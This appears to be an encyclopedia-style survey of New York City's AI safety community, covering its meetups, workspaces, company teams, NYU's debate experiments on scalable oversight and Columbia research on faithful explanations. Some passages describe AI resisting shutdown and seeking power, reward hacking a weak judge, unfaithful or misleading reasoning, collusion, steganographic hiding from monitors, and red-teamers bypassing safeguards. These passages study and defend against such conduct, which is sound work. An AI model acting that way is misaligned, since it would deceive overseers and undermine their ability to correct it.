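# New York City's AI Safety and Alignment Research Community

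## Who makes up the community and where it meets

New York City's AI safety community is a small, loosely connected group of people who study the risks of artificial intelligence or try to reduce them. Some are researchers and students at New York University, Columbia University and Cornell Tech. Others work for AI companies with Manhattan offices, for think tanks or in state politics. Much of its social life depends on people who organise events in their spare time. The community has also had a shared workspace, Collider, since at least early 2026.

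*AI safety* is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. *Alignment* is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a model that flatters its user with a false answer has an alignment problem, but a criminal getting an obedient model to write malware is a different kind of safety problem. *AI governance* covers the laws, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. Most of the concern is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. (New York State's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of such models, has its own legal definition of the term.) An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find security holes in software or whether it lies when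 doing so would earn it a better score.

### The first meetups

The idea that the city needed more than separate research groups goes back to about 2022. Someone proposed a New York hub to find talent and handle logistics for a safety research group that Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, was planning. Bowman replied on an online forum that the group had other bottlenecks for the time being, but that "there probably is more that could be done" to build or coordinate an alignment research scene in the city. The planned group became the NYU Alignment Research Group, while the wider scene took longer to develop.

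EA NYC, the local effective altruism group, made an early attempt to set up a shared workspace. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence, how to do the most good, and many regard AI as a leading risk. In an undated announcement, EA NYC and the Centre for Effective Altruism said they were opening a coworking office in Manhattan, and they asked future users about a possible second office for AI safety and work on the long-term future. A commenter noted that Berkeley, California, already had two comparable offices, both with far more demand than room. When another reader asked for news, the New York organisers were still finalising the lease and had no opening date.

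The community also met at workshops, which did not require leasing a space. The Recurse Center, a New York retreat for programmers, partnered with the AI Safety Awareness Foundation for an *AI Safety Workshop* on 7 December 2024. It was planned to begin with the state of AI and its likely next steps, then split into two technical tracks, including one in which people who could write Python but knew little about AI would build a simple neural network. The foundation's *Where is AI in 2025 and where is it going?* (2025), held in Brooklyn that spring, was a gentler introduction with demonstrations and a forecasting exercise, and 26 people signed up. *Pizza + AI Policy* (2025), an evening of talks that spring that covered how to enter the field, drew 47 people.

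By the summer of 2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, was hosting a regular series of meetups with the AI Safety Awareness Project and a local group that appears as both NYC AI Safety and AI Safety NYC. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up NYC* (2025) invited course alumni, technologists, researchers, civic leaders and curious New Yorkers to the third meetup, at 6 p.m. on 30 July at Fabrik, 20 Jay Street in Brooklyn. State Assemblymember Alex Bores was to give a short talk and take questions, followed by snacks and conversation. The invitation to the fourth, also titled *AI Safety Meet-Up NYC*, gave the theme as "AI Safety vs. AI Security" and added startup operators and policy staff from non-profits to the guest list.

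Event pages are the main record of the community's meetings, and they describe what hosts planned but seldom what resulted. Even a count of how many people "went" comes from a ticketing site and may include some who registered but did not attend.

The series was also less specific to New York than its name suggests, with the city contributing a co-host, a room and an audience. BlueDot and the AI Safety Awareness Project held the same kind of evening in other cities with other local partners. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Los Angeles* lists 93 attendees, and its *AI Safety Meet-up Boston* lists 41.

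### NYC AI Governance and Safety

NYC AI Governance and Safety (NYAIGS), a more local institution, started in the spring of 2025. Two people run it in a personal capacity: Patricia Paskov of the research institute RAND, who works on AI capability evaluations and the governance of frontier AI, and Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, who works on frontier safety and governance. In its first year, the group held happy hours, lightning talks and an event on international AI agreements (NYC AI Governance & Safety, 2025). Its holiday happy hour drew 45 people.

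The next event, in February 2026, drew 75 people. NYC AI Governance & Safety (2026) planned half an hour of drinks and small bites from six o'clock, then an hour for a welcome, lightning talks and questions, then more conversation. The spring happy hour kept the same programme and had 26 registrations at one point beforehand, though that count is a poor guide to the final turnout. Two completed events are too few to show a trend, but 75 is a respectable turnout for a weeknight event on AI policy with a closed guest list.

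NYAIGS caters to people who already work in or close to the field. The organisers say attendees come from academia, think tanks, industry, startups, philanthropy, government and media. The holiday invitation joked that it was a last chance to argue over "chain-of-thought faithfulness" (whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it actually reached its answer) and "takeoff speeds" (how abruptly AI might surpass people) before going home to relatives who had heard of neither. A newcomer would have found a BlueDot meetup easier to follow. The arrangement is cheap and informal, and it depends on two people with demanding jobs elsewhere.

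Companies sometimes host events as well. Tower Research Ventures, the investment arm of a trading firm, hosted the *NYC AI Safety Meetup @ Tower Research* for researchers and developers who work on AI safety or are interested in it, and provided food and drinks.

### Collider

The community mostly met in borrowed spaces until 2026, when Collider, in Lower Manhattan, gave it a fixed location. BlueDot Impact's *State of AI Safety 2026* (2026), which advertised an evening of talks there, describes Collider as "New York's first impact and AI safety-driven workspace". Effective altruists use "impact" to mean work that does a great deal of good, in animal welfare and global health as well as AI, so Collider is not purely an AI safety office.

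The earliest dated event there is an AI safety coworking day in February 2026, which EA NYC's *Effective Altruism NYC* calendar listed for researchers, policy professionals and people thinking of changing career. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, sponsored a second coworking day on 13 May and had 21 registrations. Collider provided the space and a vegan lunch. People were to work side by side from two until six, swap ideas and, if they liked, present unfinished work for comment.

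The State of AI Safety evening was more formal, with half an hour of networking, 45 minutes for four short talks and half an hour of questions. Peter Hase, a visiting scientist at the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, works on AI safety and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Henry Josephson was a legislative aide to Bores. Connacher Murphy, of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, was to present a survey of forecasts about AI's economic effects, and Haakon Huynh a paper on shared computing infrastructure. BlueDot, Collider and a group with the initials NYCAISF organised the evening. The national organisation was still involved in 2026, but it now had a local venue to work with.

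Collider also runs its own events. One, *The Law and the Future of AI*, had 39 registrations and featured Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that uses legal advocacy to make new technology safer. The evening was open to people with no legal training.

In the summer of 2026, CAIAC, the Columbia student club for AI safety, moved its summer paper club to the building (CAIAC, 2026). The group met for two hours every Saturday, over brunch, to discuss new research in interpretability and alignment. The club chose an off-campus room partly so that people from outside Columbia could join, and it encouraged them to apply. Participants needed some grounding in machine learning but not a university affiliation. Letting people join regardless of affiliation is probably the most useful thing a neutral venue can do for a community divided among several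 campuses and employers.

The most ambitious event on the calendar was Apart Research's *AI Collusion Research Sprint* (2026), which ran from 23 to 25 October 2026. It asked teams of one to five people to design and run controlled experiments on when AI agents collude and how an auditor could tell collusion from coincidence. One track covered markets, another covered detection, and a third covered the channels through which agents might coordinate and ways to disrupt them. Apart supplied starter code, and an ordinary laptop could run the suggested projects. The organisers particularly wanted people from quantitative finance, who are plentiful in New York and whose feel for markets suits the subject. Participants could join online, or at Collider on the Saturday and Sunday.

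One of Apart's partners for the weekend was Poseidon Research, which describes itself as an independent AI safety laboratory in New York City. It has advertised a job funded by a charitable research grant. Its research topics include interpretability, the control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and steganography, which here means hiding messages in a model's written reasoning.

That October booking is the latest sign that Collider is open. Its event listings name neither a parent organisation nor a funder, so it is harder to establish who runs and pays for it. Collider may have grown out of the NYC Impact Hub. In January 2025 Impact Ops was recruiting a project manager, at $100,000 to $110,000 a year, to set up a New York coworking hub for people in global health, animal welfare, effective altruism and AI safety. Impact Ops did not name the source of the project's seed money. The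 manager's job included finding anchor tenants, applying for grants and working out how to cover the running costs. *A High-Impact Coworking Hub*, the project's web page from its design phase, names Jessie Hsia as project manager and Joe Murray as project officer.

By the autumn the plan had become a pilot of six to nine months, and NYC Impact Hub (2025) advertised for a community manager at $60,000, with applications due by 15 October. Collider's first dated event came four months later and its purpose is nearly the same, so the two projects are probably connected, though this is an inference. If they are, Collider has outlasted its trial period and someone has found the money to keep it going.

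### Visitors

AI Safety Connect and the French AI safety centre CeSIA held the *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) at the NYC Impact Hub on the morning of 13 October. The invitation-only workshop was limited to ten people and was meant for safety researchers, evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from frontier AI companies and independent groups. They were to discuss what makes safety coordination between rival companies work, and then how to define and verify "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross. AI Safety Connect had held a larger meeting at the United Nations headquarters less than three weeks earlier.

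The UN draws other AI safety organisations to the city too. On 22 September 2026, according to its *News* page, the research organisation FAR.AI brought together UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts on the sidelines of the General Assembly to discuss radicalisation and the risk that language models help terrorists obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such meetings may give local researchers a reason to attend, but they are single events that outside organisations hold in New York because the diplomats are there, and they would happen much the same if the city had no AI safety community.

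### The AI companies

AI companies matter to the community mainly as employers. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all have offices in New York, but even a large office may have no safety staff.

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was leasing all 16 storeys of 330 Hudson Street and planned to double its New York workforce of fewer than 500. Connect CRE's *Anthropic Leases Entire Hudson Square Building in Major NYC Upsizing* put the new space at 466,000 square feet, compared with 15,000 at the old office on Sixth Avenue, and the staffing target at more than 1,000. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, attributed the move to the company's work with the city's financial institutions, media companies and cultural organisations. Because his explanation was about customers, the floor space is not a measure of safety research.

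The job advertisements provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty* (2025) places the honesty team in New York and gives preference to candidates who can work there. The team is part of Finetuning Alignment, a larger group that works on models after their initial training. The honesty team's task is to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. The duties include building classifiers that detect doubtful claims, benchmarks for honesty, and training environments that reward true answers and penalise invented ones. This is alignment research by any ordinary definition, and the clearest documented case of a company safety team in the city.

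Other Anthropic job advertisements are weaker evidence because they offer a choice of cities. *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* lists San Francisco or New York, as does *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, for a new team that prototypes ways to protect Claude and its users. These advertisements show that Anthropic would hire in New York, but the rest of the team may be in California. An older advertisement, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, included New York among several locations for work on risks from powerful future systems, but *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), from March, listed only San Francisco.

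Google DeepMind lists New York among the ten locations on its careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*. It has also advertised safety jobs based only in New York. One was Google's *Research Scientist, Frontier AI Safety and Responsibility*, an in-office job on alignment and interpretability that was removed from a jobs site in November 2025. Another was Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Safety and Alignment for Humanoid Robotics* (2026).

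It is less certain whether the company's central safety group has a presence in New York. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's job posting *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) let applicants choose between San Francisco, Mountain View and New York. The work included interpretability, stress tests of alignment methods, and ways to keep control of AI agents. An August version, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, again offered New York and gave the team's aim as reducing "existential and catastrophic risk" from artificial general intelligence. It is unknown how many team members have chosen New York. Altman's part in NYAIGS suggests that Google DeepMind has at least one person in the city who works on frontier safety and governance.

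## New York University's Alignment Research Group and its experiments

The Alignment Research Group (ARG) at New York University runs experiments on language models with long-term risks in mind. Sam Bowman, an associate professor of linguistics, data science and computer science, announced it in 2022 with about a dozen researchers and some funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted the field to grow. Bowman described university labs as mostly "labels for clusters of people", and ARG overlaps with several other machine-learning and linguistics groups at the university. Its main debate experiment tested whether people can learn the truth from experts who know more than they do and may be lying.

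### Why Bowman founded the group

Bowman gave his reasons in a founding post on an NYU website, starting with the pace of progress. Language models had matched human scores on most of the benchmarks the field considered credible in 2018 or 2019, which surprised both him and professional forecasters. Much of this progress was accidental. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, proved good at learning from a few examples and at step-by-step reasoning, though its makers had designed it for neither. Companies also had good commercial reasons to keep building larger models. Bowman thought another decade or so at this rate could plausibly bring human-like language use, reasoning and planning.

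He argued that people would then give such systems long-range goals, because a program that can write, carry out and revise a plan is useful. Developers would not need to build in such goals during training. Because developers do not understand the inner workings of modern deep-learning models, they could easily end up with a system whose pursuit of a goal they cannot meaningfully oversee.

The last step is that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish its task, and to seek extra power or resources, which would help it do so. Bowman's toy example was a system told to maximise a product's profits, which would do better still if it could coerce customers and overpower regulators. Such power-seeking and deception require a model to understand its own situation and its operators fairly well. Bowman did not see that understanding in the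 models of 2022, which was potentially reassuring but made the problem harder to study. He expected that training a more aware model to be truthful might instead teach it to "say things your developers believe, whether or not they're true".

The argument requires only that machines be competent enough and too opaque for people to check their reasoning, even if they are not conscious or human-like.

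Yann LeCun, a fellow NYU professor and a winner of the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the conclusion. In June 2023, when he was also Meta's chief AI scientist, he granted that machines would eventually outsmart people but called the idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Fortune (2023) reported. He said that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". He argued that an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that developers would not build a system they realised was unsafe. Elsewhere he has likened such fears to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*.

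The usual reply is that a machine can behave dangerously without a human lust for power. In an online exchange with LeCun, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a commenter named Elliot Olds gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist shutdown because shutdown would end the earnings. The example answers the charge of projection well but is weaker on the point about the off switch, since a system with a reason to avoid shutdown also needs the means. It also assumes that real systems will pursue their goals single-mindedly. LeCun's advice not to build unsafe systems is also incomplete, because developers must first be able to recognise one.

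Bowman saw two ways to respond to the risk from powerful AI: stop all research that leads towards it, or make sure that people build and use it responsibly. He preferred the second, and thought language researchers could contribute most by working on alignment. ARG's early projects covered methods for using an unreliable AI to help people supervise it, and experiments in which people solve a task with a tool that has information they lack. Others examined whether models that learn to be honest on easy questions stay honest on hard ones, and how far a model's stated reasoning can diverge from its behaviour.

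### Debate as a form of oversight

*Scalable oversight* methods let people judge AI output on questions they could not answer unaided. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound true, even if they are false.

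Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. In this method, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

Bowman and his colleagues tested this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions he had built with He He and other researchers. The questions are about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Someone who has read the story can usually answer, but someone who hasn't cannot, which imitates the gap between an expert AI and its supervisor.

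The first two attempts failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and choose supporting quotations. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the passage and all, some or none of this material. The workers were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate when they also saw the quotations without the arguments, so adding the arguments did not help.

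One possible reason was that neither writer could answer the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments, selected 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. When the scoring only mildly discouraged guessing, the judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate still showed no benefit when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

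### The 2023 experiment

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) kept QuALITY but changed the format. The judge saw none of the story and could question the debaters. The judge also decided when to end the debate, which gives debaters more reason not to lie because they may always face another round.

The researchers used only hard questions, which most readers with 45 seconds of access to the story had answered incorrectly and every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. For each question, the judge saw the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

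The 19 participants, who served as both judges and debaters, stood in for future AI systems and their supervisors. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

Both debaters could read the whole story. They wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software highlighted as genuine. The judge saw only the question, the two answers, the arguments and these quotations. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions. The judge also stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

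In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge dealt with one expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn, so that the judge received the same amount of material per round. The researchers intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, with one knowledgeable system and a supervisor who cannot trust it.

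Judges earned an hourly wage and competed on a leaderboard. Their score for each session was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally put on the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. Suppose a judge has put 0.7 on the right answer after one extra round. Stopping there gives a score of about −0.56. If another round raises the probability to 0.9, the score becomes about −0.25, so the round was well worth its penalty of 0.05. The logarithm also rewards honesty about doubt. A judge who is really 70% sure can expect an average of about −0.88 (before the penalty) by reporting 70%, but −1.10 by reporting 90%, because confident mistakes cost so much.

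The team collected 413 sessions, including some in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took the experts' part.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

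With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points and took fewer rounds. Because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. But the average score was below −1 in every condition except human debate, and a judge could have scored −1 by declaring a 50% chance at the start and stopping.

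The causes of wrong judgments also differed between consultancy and debate. In 52% of the wrong judgments in consultancy, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of those in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues found this encouraging, because better debaters and more patient judges could fix many of the mistakes in debate, while a more skilful liar would make consultancy worse. This reading is reasonable, but each set of percentages describes only about 25 wrong judgments, and dishonest debaters would presumably improve as well.

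With GPT-4, debate showed no advantage over consultancy, which came out two points ahead, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts, often repeated itself, and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It was also worse than humans at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right 74% of the time.

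The main result also calls for caution. Its p-value was 0.04, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if debate and consultancy were equally good. The researchers also collected the data unevenly. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers didn't add consultancy until June or AI debaters until July, and participants came and went during the study. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were well practiced in human debates but still learning to deal with consultants, which may have made consultancy look worse. Debate's advantage was still barely significant (p = 0.049) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges.

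### What later studies of debate have found

Newer AI debaters have done better than GPT-4, at least with human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), unlike the NYU experiment, tested debate on people with strong prior views. Julian Michael, one of the lead researchers in 2023, was a co-author. Two copies of the newer GPT-4o argued over claims about COVID-19 before judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics.

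In that study, as at NYU, the experts had source material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave the debaters no special documents and relied on the greater ability of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges were laypeople, about half of whom started with a false belief about the scientific or technical topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again gave no useful improvement. This supports the NYU result with a different kind of expertise gap, but 57.6% is poor supervision when random guessing gives 50%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

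People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer during training, so a practical system would probably need a weaker AI as the judge. Results with AI judges are mixed. When Carro and colleagues let AI judges begin with their own opinions, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

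*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, a strong model answered a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Debate helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This is somewhat at odds with the NYU team's emphasis on open-ended exchanges, although a judge who can see the whole problem needs them less.

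*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, went further by training a model through debate. One model played both the solver of mathematics problems and the critic, and a weaker, fixed model judged who won. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, a problem known as *reward hacking*. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it stayed near its peak for much longer. This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques.

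*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together, instead of competing, to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

### Unfaithful explanations and GPQA

A judge could also try to supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, but that helps only if the written reasoning is faithful. Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as making "(A)" the correct option in every worked example or having the user suggest an answer. If the cue alone changed the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

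The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues and often gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer. Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. In 2025, Anthropic researchers, again including Bowman, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Researchers at Columbia and NYU have also studied whether a model's explanation helps people predict its other answers.

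GPQA, also from 2023, came out of the search for harder questions for oversight experiments. David Rein, another lead researcher on the debate experiment, and his colleagues had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with free use of the web. The questions suited oversight experiments because the answers were known but a non-expert judge could not easily look them up.

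GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, and AI developers soon adopted GPQA as a measure of scientific ability. Elasky and colleagues cite it as an example of graduate-level science that both leading and freely downloadable models now handle successfully. The questions may still be useful for their original purpose, because laypeople find the answers just as hard to check as before.

### The group today

Bowman now works at Anthropic, which has a New York office. He writes on his website that he led ARG "during 2022-24" and is on long-term leave from NYU. At Anthropic he leads a research group on AI alignment and welfare, according to *Sam Bowman*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. However, NYU (2026) listed Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as ARG's leaders in a notice of 30 July. Bowman may have kept a formal role, but his own account is probably the better guide to who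 runs the group day to day. Some of the notice's details may be out of date, since it lists He as an assistant professor, while her faculty page, NYU's *He He*, lists her as an associate professor.

He He's research interests are close to the group's original agenda. MATS's page *He He* lists scalable oversight, monitoring and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He's *Publications* page includes *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025, with Bowman among the co-authors. Kenton and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that training on human ratings can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong, a concern similar to one raised in the group's founding post.

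ARG's selection for Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance prompted the July notice. The alliance is a network of universities on six continents that work with the company on AI safety and security. Microsoft gave ARG $25,000 to spend on its research as it chose. The 2023 debate experiment alone had funding from Open Philanthropy, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the National Science Foundation, as well as free use of GPT-4 from OpenAI.

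## Research at Columbia and Cornell Tech

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues at Columbia, NYU and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed measuring the *counterfactual simulatability* of a model's explanations. By this measure, a good explanation of one answer should let a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, which is useful to a supervisor who wants to know how the model will answer the next one. Four of the eight authors were at Columbia and two were at NYU, including He He. Unlike the NYU work on unfaithful chains of thought, the method does not depend on planting a misleading cue.

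### Predicting a model from its explanations

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, which contains bacon, is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when the researchers asked, it answered that it is not. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

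To run the test, the researchers have a model answer a question and explain its answer. A language model then writes related questions, called *counterfactuals*. For each one, a reader works out what answer the explanation implies, or decides that it implies none. The researchers compare these predictions with the tested model's actual answers. Readers may use common sense to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks.

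An explanation gets two scores:

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

If an explanation implies answers to six out of ten questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or about 83%. Its generality depends on how varied the six questions are. The explanation "humans do not eat meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork."

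Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks, answering yes/no questions that need several steps of factual reasoning and choosing which of two replies people would prefer. The models explained their answers either beforehand, in a chain of thought, or afterwards. For the factual questions, three online workers who passed a qualifying exam judged each counterfactual. On the preference task, the workers agreed only weakly with one another, so the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge instead.

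| Precision of explanations | GPT-3.5, before answering | GPT-3.5, after answering | GPT-4, before answering | GPT-4, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Each question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time, and a score of about 80% on the factual questions is not impressive. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer also made little difference. The researchers had expected a chain of thought to be more informative, because the model can draw on that reasoning when it writes its answer.

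Explanations that people found convincing were no more precise than others. The correlation between precision and people's ratings of plausibility was about 0.01, while different raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.39. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour more predictable.

The experiment's main gap is that it did not measure how well readers could predict the answers without an explanation. A reader who is right 80% of the time with one might have reached 75% after seeing only the original answer.

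*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added that comparison, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from answering more often. Human participants also predicted GPT-4's answers better with explanations. But the benefit varied greatly with how the researchers had altered the original question, so any single figure is hard to generalise.

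A larger study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion with newer models. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most pairs came from real datasets. One pair might be the records of two heart patients who differed in no more than two features. The researchers avoided counterfactuals written by a language model because these can test the wrong thing. In one example from the earlier study, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, and a reader cannot predict the model's answer without knowing what it believes a dollar bill weighs.

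Mayne and colleagues measured the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

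But some explanations misled all five of the AI models making the predictions. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 8% for the most capable ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A supervisor looking for hidden bias or deception would care more about such cases than about the average gain.

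Chen and McKeown's group at Columbia has extended the test from two-way choices to longer answers. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and checked whether these carried over to new outputs. Precision was between 0.81 and 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical result is less certain because GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and got only 57% of it right, compared with 96% for news. However, precision rose to 1.00 when the researchers gave the model its original explanation to follow, so the method probably doesn't fully account for the low score.

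### A safe harbor for people who test AI

These experiments used questions that no company would object to. Other tests require a researcher to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce something harmful, which companies usually forbid. In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, which defends free speech through litigation and research, published a proposed remedy, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. It summarises a longer paper of the same name by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) and accompanied an open letter to AI companies.

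None of the paper's 23 authors listed Columbia as an affiliation, but the idea has roots there because the institute had earlier proposed a safe harbor for people who study social media platforms.

Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this testing. A researcher who broke the terms could lose an account without explanation or face a lawsuit. Longpre's team knew of account suspensions for public-interest research at four companies. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Some companies protected security researchers, but mainly those looking for conventional faults such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

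The evidence that such rules deter research comes mostly from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who gave up on the work. That omission would tend to understate the problem.

The proposal asks companies for two voluntary commitments. Under the *legal safe harbor*, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The promise would cover the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and the part of copyright law that bans bypassing technical protections. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

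The *technical safe harbor* would protect researchers' accounts. A university or another independent body could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

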